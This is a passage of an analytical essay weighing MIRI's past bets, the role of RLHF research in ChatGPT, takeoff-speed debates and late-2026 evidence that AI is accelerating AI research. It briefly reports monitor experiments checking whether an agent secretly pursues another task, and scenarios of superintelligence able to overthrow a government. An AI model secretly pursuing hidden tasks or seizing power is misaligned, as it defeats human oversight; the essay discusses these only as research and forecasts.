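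Habryka replied that much of the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment did, and guessed that it should count three to five times as much. This would turn Christiano's one to two weeks into roughly three to ten. When he read that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half. These rough guesses do not cover the entry of more people into the field, which Christiano thought was probably the more important effect.

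#### Whether speeding up now slows things down later

Christiano also thought that faster early progress could prevent a more sudden jump later. If developers avoided RLHF, he argued, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be faster and more abrupt once they noticed. The unused potential that builds up in the meantime is called an overhang. He would also have preferred the first transformative AI to cost $10 billion to train instead of $1 billion, because a developer already spending $10 billion has less room to increase its spending quickly.

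Ngo thinks people used this argument to excuse whatever they already wanted to do. Some used it to justify improving algorithms, and others to justify increasing investment or public awareness. Each group assumed that something else would limit the pace, but if safety researchers speed up every ingredient, nothing slows progress. Altman told Ngo that faster progress would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make the overhang larger.

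A commenter on *What just happened?* replied that faster work was supposed to make AGI arrive when there was less hardware to run it on, not to make it arrive later. Each further step would then take longer, giving people more months to study systems that were almost dangerous. This is a coherent reason to accept some acceleration, but another commenter thought it had aged badly, because AI may begin to automate its own research just as spending on hardware is growing fastest. In that case, the early work would have brought the dangerous period forward without slowing it much.

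#### What the research achieved

Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on human supervision of advanced AI, raised a different objection to Ngo's argument. He argued that many of the faults that make AI less useful as a product are alignment faults, so progress on alignment will almost always help sell it. The fact that safety research helped capabilities therefore does not show that it did more harm than good. Marks wanted Ngo to count the benefits too, including that current systems do much less damage than they could and write out much of their reasoning in language that people can monitor.

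Marks also defended the order of Christiano's work. If researchers had tried debate without first testing plain RLHF, they could not have told whether the debate was helping or the results came entirely from the human ratings.

Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than people expected, but thought most of this was luck. He told another commenter that he could not show that the costs outweighed the benefits, because that depends on too many guesses about what would otherwise have happened. His case rested on how people had reasoned. For example, Christiano's defence originally did not mention ChatGPT, which Ngo thought was far below Christiano's usual standard.

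### Who objected beforehand

A commenter on *The problem of graceful deference* said that drawing young people into AI seemed to be one of the community's main effects, and doubted that the world was better off for it. Benson-Tilsen found this plausible and allowed that people might have begun to predict it by 2015 or 2018, but challenged the commenter to name someone who had foreseen by 2006 or 2010 that raising the alarm would backfire.

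Some early objections come close. Yudkowsky worried in 2008 that money would attract scientists who did not care about the problem. In 2012 Dai warned that members of a Friendly AI team might leave and use what they had learned to start an AGI project, which is roughly what happened when Amodei and others left OpenAI. But Dai meant that a secret project could lose control of its knowledge, not that a public warning could create competitors. Judging by these debates, nobody met Benson-Tilsen's challenge for the years before DeepMind began.

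Early objections to OpenAI are better documented. Scott Alexander published his in the month it launched, though he was mainly concerned about its promise to share its research. In April 2017, soon after Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, Ben Hoffman published *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that people had tried to warn the world about AI, that donors had listened and given money to solve the problem, and that OpenAI was using the money to make it worse. Critics make nearly the same charge against OpenAI today, but Hoffman made it more than five years before ChatGPT. Ngo found very few other public discussions of the question from before ChatGPT.

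Some researchers also objected privately. An OpenAI researcher who worked near the WebGPT team remembers telling everyone involved that the argument about honesty was obviously bad. If Ngo is right that Christiano opposed building larger models, Christiano also kept his disagreement inside the company. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there, and thinks this silence led people to take Christiano's reputation as support for OpenAI's strategy. Ngo adds that he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better.

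RLHF attracted less opposition than later criticism might suggest. A commenter on *What just happened?* pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised an early OpenAI paper that used RLHF to train a model to summarise text. Yudkowsky said he was pleased because the researchers had expected the method to break down if they pushed it too far, and then measured when it did. Ngo was surprised, and said this moved him somewhat towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

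### Whether others would have built the same systems

Much of the technology behind ChatGPT had no connection with the alignment community. Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network that nearly all large language models use. Alec Radford at OpenAI, who was not working on safety, introduced the practice of training a transformer on large amounts of text before adapting it to particular tasks. Google, Facebook and many universities were also working on AI. Ngo himself rejects Hao's view that only OpenAI could have produced large language models, arguing that computing power was becoming cheaper for everyone. One of his critics puts the community's total effect at no more than two to four years.

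Two to four years could still matter a great deal. Another commenter argued that companies will work on the obvious problems when they appear, so delay would mainly help by giving people more time to work on problems that are harder to see and have less commercial value.

The reply that somebody else would have done it is also weaker when it comes from people who compete with one another. Researchers who worried about AI helped to build the early chatbots at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and each group could point to the others as a reason to continue. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT came out and held it back to avoid speeding up the race. If so, another company could also have released one in 2022, which supports the reply. But many of Anthropic's researchers had worked on safety at OpenAI, so its chatbot does not show what would have happened without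 such researchers.

People who argue that others would have done their work anyway also have to apply that argument to the good they did. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* told Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his own work had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently matters a lot in science. He accepted that this was also true of harm, and that people had to compare the size of the benefit with the size of the harm.

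Better evidence would come from groups that had no ties to the community. The community's effect on the date would look small if internal records showed that such a group was close to releasing a similar chatbot in 2022, and much larger if they showed that these groups began serious work only after ChatGPT or after hiring people from OpenAI. DeepMind's slow start on language models fits the second pattern, but it is one company, and its leaders had unusually strong views about which research would lead to AGI. Records of DeepMind's first fundraising would be the most useful for studying its own founding, since they could show whether anyone besides Thiel was willing to invest.

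## The forecasts behind the strategy

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic advanced by hiring large teams and buying enormous amounts of computing power. MIRI had instead planned for a world in which a few people with the right ideas could overtake everyone else. Its other plans also relied on forecasts, and there was a competing forecast for each.

| MIRI's bet | Forecast behind it | Rival forecast | By December 2026 |
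|---|---|---|---|
| A small team builds the first superhuman AI | A few deep insights matter more than money and hardware | Progress needs many small improvements from many people (Hanson) | Failed |
| The builders must get everything right beforehand | One AI improves itself too fast for anyone to react | Weaker AI changes the world for years first (Christiano) | Undecided |
| The main task is to give the AI the right goals | Advanced AI acts in the world by itself | Advanced AI can remain a tool that only gives answers (Karnofsky) | Held so far |
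| Finish the mathematics before building | Smarter-than-human AI is probably decades away | Neural networks could get there within years (Leike) | Undecided, but MIRI's date looks too late |

### The 2008 debate

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company plans to develop tools that improve one another, keep the best versions for itself, and emerge only when it is productive enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Much of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the exchange, is about whether one group could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

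The nearest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped the team much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why this would be different for a small team of AIs.

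Yudkowsky thought AI would differ crucially from Engelbart's tools because an AI that understood its own design could improve its ability to make improvements. Human brains produced science and technology, but no scientist has been able to use a discovery to redesign the brain that made it. Yudkowsky therefore thought past economic growth was a poor guide to AI progress. He also expected the returns to self-improvement to be high, because natural selection, working at a roughly constant rate, had not needed exponentially more time for each increase in the intelligence of human ancestors.

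Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, used two equations to show how progress changes when gains in ability speed up research. Let *y* be the level of ability, *t* the time and *m* a constant. If the researchers' own ability never changes, progress is steady and *y* = *mt*. If every gain in ability also speeds up research, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and ability grows exponentially as e<sup>*mt*</sup>, like a bond whose owner reinvests the interest. He expected that an AI that rewrote itself would either gain too little from each improvement to sustain further ones, or grow even faster than this curve. He thought humans could keep up only if the returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

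One reader objected that the second equation sets no boundary between fast and slow growth. The doubling time is about 0.69 ÷ *m*, so ability doubles about every ten years if *m* is 0.07 a year and about every four days if *m* is 70. A keyhole appears only in a more general equation, such as d*y*/d*t* = *my*<sup>*p*</sup>. Each doubling takes longer than the last if *p* is less than 1, and less time if *p* is more than 1. Yudkowsky's conclusion required *p* to be above 1 or *m* to be very large, and nobody had measured either.

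Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a takeoff lasting months when he admitted that nobody could calculate its course. He answered that people can estimate how small a target is without knowing exactly where an asteroid will go. A third reader thought a real AI would have short, already efficient code and a mind made of a vast network of learned numbers, too complicated for the AI to understand and rewrite. This describes today's systems well. The reader conceded that such an AI might still build a better successor.

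Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was relying on a new and untested theory. The arrival of humans, farming and industry seemed to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, whereas Yudkowsky's theory implied that the arrival of humans should have mattered far more than the other two. Hanson also objected that Yudkowsky gave writing and science leading roles in human history, even though few early farmers could write and what people wrote did little to help them farm.

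Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about who would benefit than about speed. Hanson had predicted that AI would make the world economy double in between a month and a year, but he expected the gains to be widely spread. He listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and others that hold it back, such as rivals who can copy it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added the speed at which competitors can turn their results into further improvements. He thought this explained why human brains, but not Engelbart, had taken over the world.

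Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later compared AI self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, which corresponds to an AI that gains little from improving itself. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's view was like a *k* slightly above 1, and his own like a *k* well above 1. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If a few of the neutrons had not come out late, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. Similarly, an AI that could improve its own software would not have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

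The small-team plan made sense only if Yudkowsky was right that takeoff would be fast, that the crucial insights would be few and usable without great resources, and that the winner's lead would be decisive. If progress came instead from thousands of small insights, a handful of people working in secret would miss most of them and fall behind, and any AI they built would be one among many. They could still do useful safety research, but they would have little reason to expect their AI to decide the future. Even a sudden takeoff would not have been enough if starting one took the resources of a large company.

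The institute was fairly confident that takeoff would be rapid. Salamon (2011), who worked there, wrote that the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff appeared "comparatively small, although non-negligible".

### Christiano's slower takeoff

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be very disruptive.

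Christiano argued that before anybody builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already extremely valuable. Many people will be looking for profitable improvements, so a single project is unlikely to find a huge one that everyone else has missed. Yudkowsky had taken the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which share about 95 per cent of their DNA, as a hint that general intelligence can appear suddenly once the last part is in place. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for their ability to build a civilisation, whereas AI developers do select for usefulness and so should find most of the intermediate steps.

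Ngo's view that events have vindicated Christiano is right about the approach to human-level AI. Companies sold imperfect language models to huge numbers of people for years, and each generation was better than the last. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026.

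The takeoff starts from roughly human-level AI, and world output is still growing by only a few per cent a year. If AI takes over AI research before the wider economy speeds up, Christiano's forecast could still prove wrong by his own test.

### The evidence in late 2026

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

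The estimate is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The figure also depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

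Most of the tasks also had clear right answers. The research group Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration, which began around 2024 with the first reasoning models, AIs trained to work through a problem before answering. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, it warned that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Her calculation has three steps:

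1. AI improves through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall rate.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of the amount of work, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done.
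3. Easy improvements run out sooner when progress is faster, so by now the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI sped up their work about 12 times. If AI keeps speeding up researchers, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in the same calculation, progress only doubles even if researchers work ten times as fast, because they still have to wait for experiments. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

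Forecasters had not expected this. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Patel put the question to two researchers later that month in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, disagreed mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed supply of computing power. In this scenario, better AIs would use the same chips more efficiently to make still better AIs, and might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil put the chance of this happening in the next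 three years at 10 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent and thought AI research would probably become fully automated in 2027.

This is close to what Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about, except that the AI would start in a huge data centre instead of a basement. Christiano, who argued for a slower takeoff, now takes a very fast one seriously. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), another episode of Patel's podcast, he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down.

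Whether a takeoff would be local is also unsettled. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson still considered it rare for a technology to advance in large jumps, to improve abilities broadly, or to stay secret inside one project for long. One reader replied that an AI able to improve itself would tend to produce large jumps and broad improvements together. Several companies have stayed close to the front, as Hanson would have expected. But they have stronger models that they have not released, and Anthropic said it had redacted METR's report to avoid speeding up other developers. If AI does most of the research, a company could build a large lead in private before its rivals had time to copy its work.

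The forecast that a small team could build superhuman AI has proved much less accurate. Nobody has come close with a few programmers and ordinary computers, and a fast takeoff now would begin inside a large company. Yudkowsky may still be right about the speed of takeoff, but being right about that would not have made MIRI's plan feasible.

MIRI's 2014 forecast of a date after 2050 also looks too late. Even Erdil, who expects slower progress than many others, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. A research programme in pure mathematics made more sense when MIRI expected to have several decades.

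### Tools or agents

MIRI expected the AI to act on its goals, however fast the takeoff. In his May 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky argued that MIRI had neglected a safer kind of system, which he called a tool.

Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to a person, along with its likely results and the alternatives, and the person decides. Karnofsky's example was again Google Maps, and he thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in almost any software. He distinguished a tool from an "oracle", an AI that has goals of its own and that its makers try to keep locked up. A tool would have no goal to pursue and so no reason to trick anyone. It might even help researchers design a safe agent, well enough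 to make earlier work on Friendly AI unnecessary.

Karnofsky answered several objections in advance:

- **An AI that improves itself will become an agent.** He replied that people could run the process for a fixed number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. He also expected strong AI to come before this kind of self-improvement, or at the same time.
- **A tool will take dangerous actions to collect data.** He replied that it could work with the data it had and explain what else it needed.
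- **People will build agents to gain power over their rivals.** He replied that anyone reckless enough to do this would ignore Friendliness theory too, so the remedy was security to stop them.

Muehlhauser, who read a draft, agreed that the institute had not written a clear answer to the argument about tools. Yudkowsky published a reply that June. He argued that Google Maps is safe because its programmers know what makes a good route and drivers can judge the result. A superhuman AI planning something like a new economy would have to choose from far more plans than it could show anyone, and would have to decide which consequences were worth mentioning. Doing this well would require knowing what people cared about, which was much of the problem that Friendly AI was meant to solve. He also thought it unfair to blame the institute for not refuting an idea that hardly anyone else had proposed.

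Branwen later argued on economic grounds that people would turn tools into agents even if the tools worked well. An agent would not have to wait for a person to approve each step, and it could learn faster by choosing what to try next.

That is largely what happened. The first popular chatbots were close to Karnofsky's tools, since they produced text and left the user to act on it. Companies then let the same kind of model run programs, use websites and work for hours without supervision. Many software developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR has also run experiments in which a second AI watches an agent for signs that it is secretly pursuing another task.

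Karnofsky was right that developers could build very useful AI that only gave answers. He wrongly expected this to remain the normal way of using AI, and according to Branwen he eventually abandoned the idea. He had treated the pressure to build agents mainly as a problem of reckless people seeking power, but ordinary users wanted agents because they save time. The institute was also partly wrong about what agents would be like. It expected programmers to give the AI an explicit goal to maximise, but today's agents are neural networks whose goals, so far as they have any, come from training. Nobody yet knows whether a more capable agent of this kind would pursue one goal as relentlessly as the institute feared.

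### Yudkowsky's track record

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, published a review of Yudkowsky's past predictions on the Effective Altruism Forum. It covered more than takeoff:

- **Nanotechnology.** In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky expected molecular machines to arrive by about 2010 and probably cause human extinction. This failed.
- **His own AI project.** In about 2001, he thought his small team could build a transformative AI, perhaps by 2010. This failed too.
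- **A sudden, local takeoff.** He was very confident in 2008 that a small project could cause one without much computing power. The part about small projects and computing power has failed, while the speed remains undecided.
- **The early arguments for AI risk.** Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had treated them as nearly decisive, although they focused on a specific kind of catastrophe to which many safety researchers later gave less weight. Whether the catastrophe will happen is undecided.
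- **Coherence arguments.** These are mathematical arguments that an agent must act as if it were maximising some single measure of value, or else others can exploit it. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had read too much into them about how real AIs would behave. This is undecided as well.

Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had not acknowledged his mixed record.

Garfinkel acknowledged that his list was not a fair sample and called the examples cherry-picked. Some years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and come to think that a dramatic and overconfident prediction had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. He picked the first examples that came to mind, realised that they might not be representative, and later regretted not explaining this in the review. He also thought he should perhaps have left out the coherence arguments, after commenters suggested a more favourable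 reading of what Yudkowsky had meant. On takeoff, he claimed only that the arguments available in the early and mid-2000s had been too weak to justify great confidence.

One critic replied that pioneers always have a mixed record, and that others look better mainly because they never made large claims. Another objected to judging Yudkowsky by predictions more than 20 years old that he had since disowned. Garfinkel defended the nanotechnology example, arguing that most young people with a mistaken theory do not spend years acting on it, and that the nanotechnology prediction closely resembled Yudkowsky's current prediction about AI.

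The review left out the institute's original forecast, that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. In December 1998, about five years before Yudkowsky gave up this view, Bostrom told him on a mailing list that an AI could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally.

Branwen, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, thought the review had misjudged the debate with Hanson. Deep learning produced simple, general systems that a programmer can describe in a few dozen lines of code. Small changes to that code can make a large difference, and a single design has replaced the separate methods of whole fields. Branwen considered this much closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to what Hanson did, since Hanson had favoured many specialised programs. Yudkowsky had also claimed only that neural networks would be very dangerous and hard to make safe, never that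 they could not work.

Garfinkel conceded part of this. Hanson had praised Cyc, which tried to give a computer common sense through facts entered by hand and now looks like a dead end. But he had also stressed computing power and accumulated knowledge, both of which turned out to matter enormously. Garfinkel thought nobody had built anything significant on Yudkowsky's own design for an AI.

Hanson underestimated how much one general method could do, and Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would cost to make that method work. The cost was what mattered for the small-team plan, because a simple design is of little use to a group that cannot afford to train it.

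## How far the errors could have been foreseen

Garfinkel and his critics already knew how most of Yudkowsky's predictions had turned out. Anyone who reads Dai's old objections today also knows what became of the institute's plans, which makes it hard to test his claim that the mistakes seemed obvious at the time. To test it fairly, readers have to work out what a careful person could have known in 2004 or 2013, but psychologists have found that people are bad at setting aside what they have learned since.

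### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after an event has happened, that it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, reported experiments in which students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events. One account described a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war had four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. One group estimated the chance of each ending without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence presenting one ending as true, a different ending for each group.

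Students who did not know the ending gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in every one, people who believed the reported ending had happened rated it as more likely than people who did not know the ending. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. Students who thought the British had won also gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats.

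Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. When he asked students to guess how people who did not know the ending had answered, knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three replications. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect, and the other two failed. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, and only a small effect when they pooled all their comparisons. The summaries of the two failures contain almost the same sentence, so they may describe the same data. The bias may be weaker than originally reported, but it is still a good reason to check memories against dated documents.

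Dai is partly protected from hindsight bias because he published many of his objections at the time. But he also writes, in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, that people had either raised the general idea of hidden dangers or should have found it obvious, though he had no name for illegible safety problems until much later. His claim that it should have been obvious is a guess about what other people could see, and Fischhoff's students made such guesses badly even when they were trying to ignore the outcome.

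Outcome bias makes a decision seem better or worse depending on how it turned out, and it can appear even when everyone knows the odds. For *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (wrong and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. The students rated the doctor's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

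Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but it had affected their ratings too. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). They showed each person only one outcome and found a larger effect.

One commenter on *The problem of graceful deference* rejected the distinction, arguing that nobody can judge a strategy conclusively until its results are known. But people have to choose between strategies before then, and this argument would leave them no way to do so.

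Baron and Hershey point out that when people judging a decision do not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision-maker missed or ignored a warning. This applies to the closed programme that MIRI began in 2017, because outsiders never saw most of the reasoning behind it. It applies much less to the 2013 plan, whose supporters and critics argued in public. Readers can judge those arguments directly, so the plan's failure should add little evidence.

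### Five questions for an objection

Five questions help to separate a critic who foresaw an error from one who merely disliked the plan:

1. Did the critic make the objection before the outcome was known?
2. Was it specific enough for the institute to act on?
3. Did it reach the people who were deciding?
4. Did the critic's reason match the way the bet failed?
5. Was a better option available?

| Bet | Early objection | Before? | Specific? | Reached them? | Reason matched? | Better option? |
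|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small team builds a Friendly AI | Dai, 2012–13: it could not know its philosophy was right | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, technical work stalled first | Probably, more open research |
| A small project can pull far ahead | Hanson, 2008: progress needs many people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, plan for a slower takeoff too |
| Friendly AI before smarter humans | Dai, 2011: safe AI may need smarter builders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only with a long delay |
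| No political campaign | Hibbard, 2003: safety needs government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Unknown, nobody tried |
| Agent foundations as the main research | Open Philanthropy's advisers, 2016: little use if deep learning succeeds soon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a wider mix |
| Closed research | LessWrong users, 2018: outsiders cannot help or find mistakes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unknown | Yes, a few trusted reviewers |
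| Deleting Roko's post | LessWrong users, 2010: it looks paranoid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, a private request |
| Takeover as the main danger | Dai, 2013: competing AIs are dangerous too | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undecided | Yes, some work on other dangers |
| Advanced AI will be an agent | Karnofsky, 2012: it can remain a tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the bet has held | No |
| Warnings will not feed a race | None found from before 2010 | No | – | – | – | Unclear |

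Most of the objections pass the first three tests. The critics were specific, and the institute usually heard them. Hanson, for example, argued with Yudkowsky on their blog in 2008 and again in person in 2011, and their book includes a transcript of the second debate. But the institute did not always answer the objections it heard. Dai noticed in 2025 that Yudkowsky had never responded to many of his posts and comments.

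### When a critic is right for another reason

MIRI gave up its plan in 2020, and the reason it gave was that alignment had proved technically too hard. Dai's main arguments had instead concerned the team's philosophy, the dangers it might overlook and its right to act for everyone else.

Dai told Yudkowsky in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* that, apart from the risk of bringing AI sooner, he would "certainly want" him to try if plain failure were the only worry. The institute then failed in roughly that way.

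Dai may still deserve credit. He thought the plan had several separate faults, and a technical obstacle stopped it before most of them could matter. Its failure does not disprove dangers that the team never reached. In the bypass case, if people should not judge the doctor by the outcome, they should not judge the doctor's critic by it either. Someone who advised against the operation because 8 per cent of patients died gave equally good advice whether or not this patient lived.

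But that credit is for good reasoning, not for a successful prediction. Anyone can assess Dai's reasoning by reading it, and may well find it convincing, but an objection counts as a correct prediction only if it said something about how the plan would fail. Habryka gave Dai "Bayes points" for doubting the plan, which is LessWrong's term for credit for having given a high probability to what happened. These points are hard to count here because neither Dai nor Yudkowsky seems to have published a probability that the plan would fail.

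Dai's arguments about philosophy, hidden dangers and consent could still be good reasons to oppose an AI company's plan, even if the company has much better technical methods than MIRI had. But MIRI's failure did not test those arguments, so nobody can cite it as proof that they are right.

Other objections fit what happened better. Dai argued in 2011 that smarter builders were needed, and Karnofsky argued in 2013 that a larger field was needed. A commenter raised a simpler objection with Yudkowsky in the summer of 2013, in the LessWrong discussion *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* The commenter said that MIRI was racing researchers who were working on an easier problem, and that getting 80 per cent of the way would be useless if those researchers finished first.

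Yudkowsky had been optimistic mainly because nobody else seemed to be doing the work. He compared the problem to a rope that hardly anyone was pulling on, and said that a problem does not become harder because it is important. Both are reasonable grounds for expecting progress, but the commenter was asking about winning. When pressed, Yudkowsky replied that people sometimes do the impossible and that he did not know how to estimate the probability. He mentioned his own unlikely successes, including a very popular Harry Potter story.

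MIRI also had its own reasons to expect to lose the race. In Open Philanthropy's published transcript of the October 2013 meeting, MIRI's side says the fastest route to AGI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrow AI programs. Such a system would be very different from one designed for safety from the beginning. Anyone who believed this should have expected less careful developers to arrive first, unless the careful team had an enormous lead in ideas.

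It is less clear whether people could also have known that the technical problem was too hard. One commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* thought it might have been possible, because minds are complicated and nobody knew what values were or how intelligence worked, but was unsure that this would have justified much confidence. These facts were available in 2004, but people could have said similar things about many problems that researchers later solved.

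A high chance of failure did not by itself make the work a mistake. Shulman pointed out in the 2013 discussion that most laboratories working on malaria vaccines will never invent one. Governments had spent more than $100 million tracking asteroids, although he put the yearly chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at about one in 100 million. This is a good defence of giving MIRI a modest budget, but it was not the one Yudkowsky used. As the commenter understood him, he refused to justify MIRI by multiplying a tiny chance of success by an enormous benefit, so he needed the chance to be at least moderate.

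### Counting the objections that failed

Several thousand old posts and comments discuss the institute, so a reader who knows how a bet turned out can usually find one that matches the outcome. The students who thought the British had won similarly picked out the officers' caution. A fair assessment of the critics must also include the objections that proved wrong.

Some of the best-known objections from outside now look mistaken. In 2013 a blogger called the Singularity "borderline pseudoscience". In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he thought the danger was too distant to deserve attention. Eleven years later, AI does a growing share of the research that produces better AI, and governments and companies argue about how to control it.

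A milder kind of scepticism is harder to judge. Shulman mentioned in 2013 that Bill Gates and Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, took the risk seriously but thought it was too early to act. They were partly right about technical work, since much of the mathematics from those years has little to do with today's systems. But a political campaign or a programme to make humans smarter would have had to start then to have enough time.

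When a critic also objects to good plans, the critic's objections are weaker evidence that a plan is bad. Suppose 50 plans are good and 50 are bad, and a critic objects to 80 per cent of the bad ones and 60 per cent of the good ones. The critic will object to 40 bad plans and 30 good ones. If we know only that the critic objects to a plan, the chance that it is bad is 40 in 70, or 57 per cent, which is hardly more than the 50 per cent chance for a plan picked at random.

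Now suppose the critic still objects to 80 per cent of the bad plans but to only 20 per cent of the good ones. The critic then objects to 40 bad plans and 10 good ones, so an objection raises the chance that a plan is bad to 80 per cent. Both critics catch the same number of bad plans, so lists of their successes would look identical. Even three critics of the first kind, all objecting independently, would raise the chance only to about 70 per cent, and an objection from someone who objects to every plan would not change it.

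Ng was close to this last case in his view of the institute. He dismissed its whole subject, so his opposition could not help anyone choose between a small secret team and a public campaign. Dai was more selective. He supported some of the institute's work but opposed its plan to build an AI. Ngo complained that Dai's scepticism could apply to almost anything, which is in effect a worry that Dai would oppose good plans as well as bad ones. Nobody has counted how many good plans Dai or the other critics opposed.

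The calculation applies to people who know that a critic objected but have not studied the reasons, such as a donor in 2013 with only an afternoon to spare. It does not apply to the institute's leaders, who had time to examine each argument and could have judged it on its merits.

### A verdict on each bet

Several people foresaw that a small team would probably lose the race. Hanson had given the main reason by 2008, and by 2013 the objection was common. The founders had less information to judge by in 2000. People also foresaw the danger that Dai stressed, that a team would launch a flawed design in good faith, but it never had a chance to happen.

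The harm from deleting Roko's post was easier to foresee. Users warned almost at once that the deletion would do more harm than the post, and Yudkowsky could have lifted the ban long before he did.

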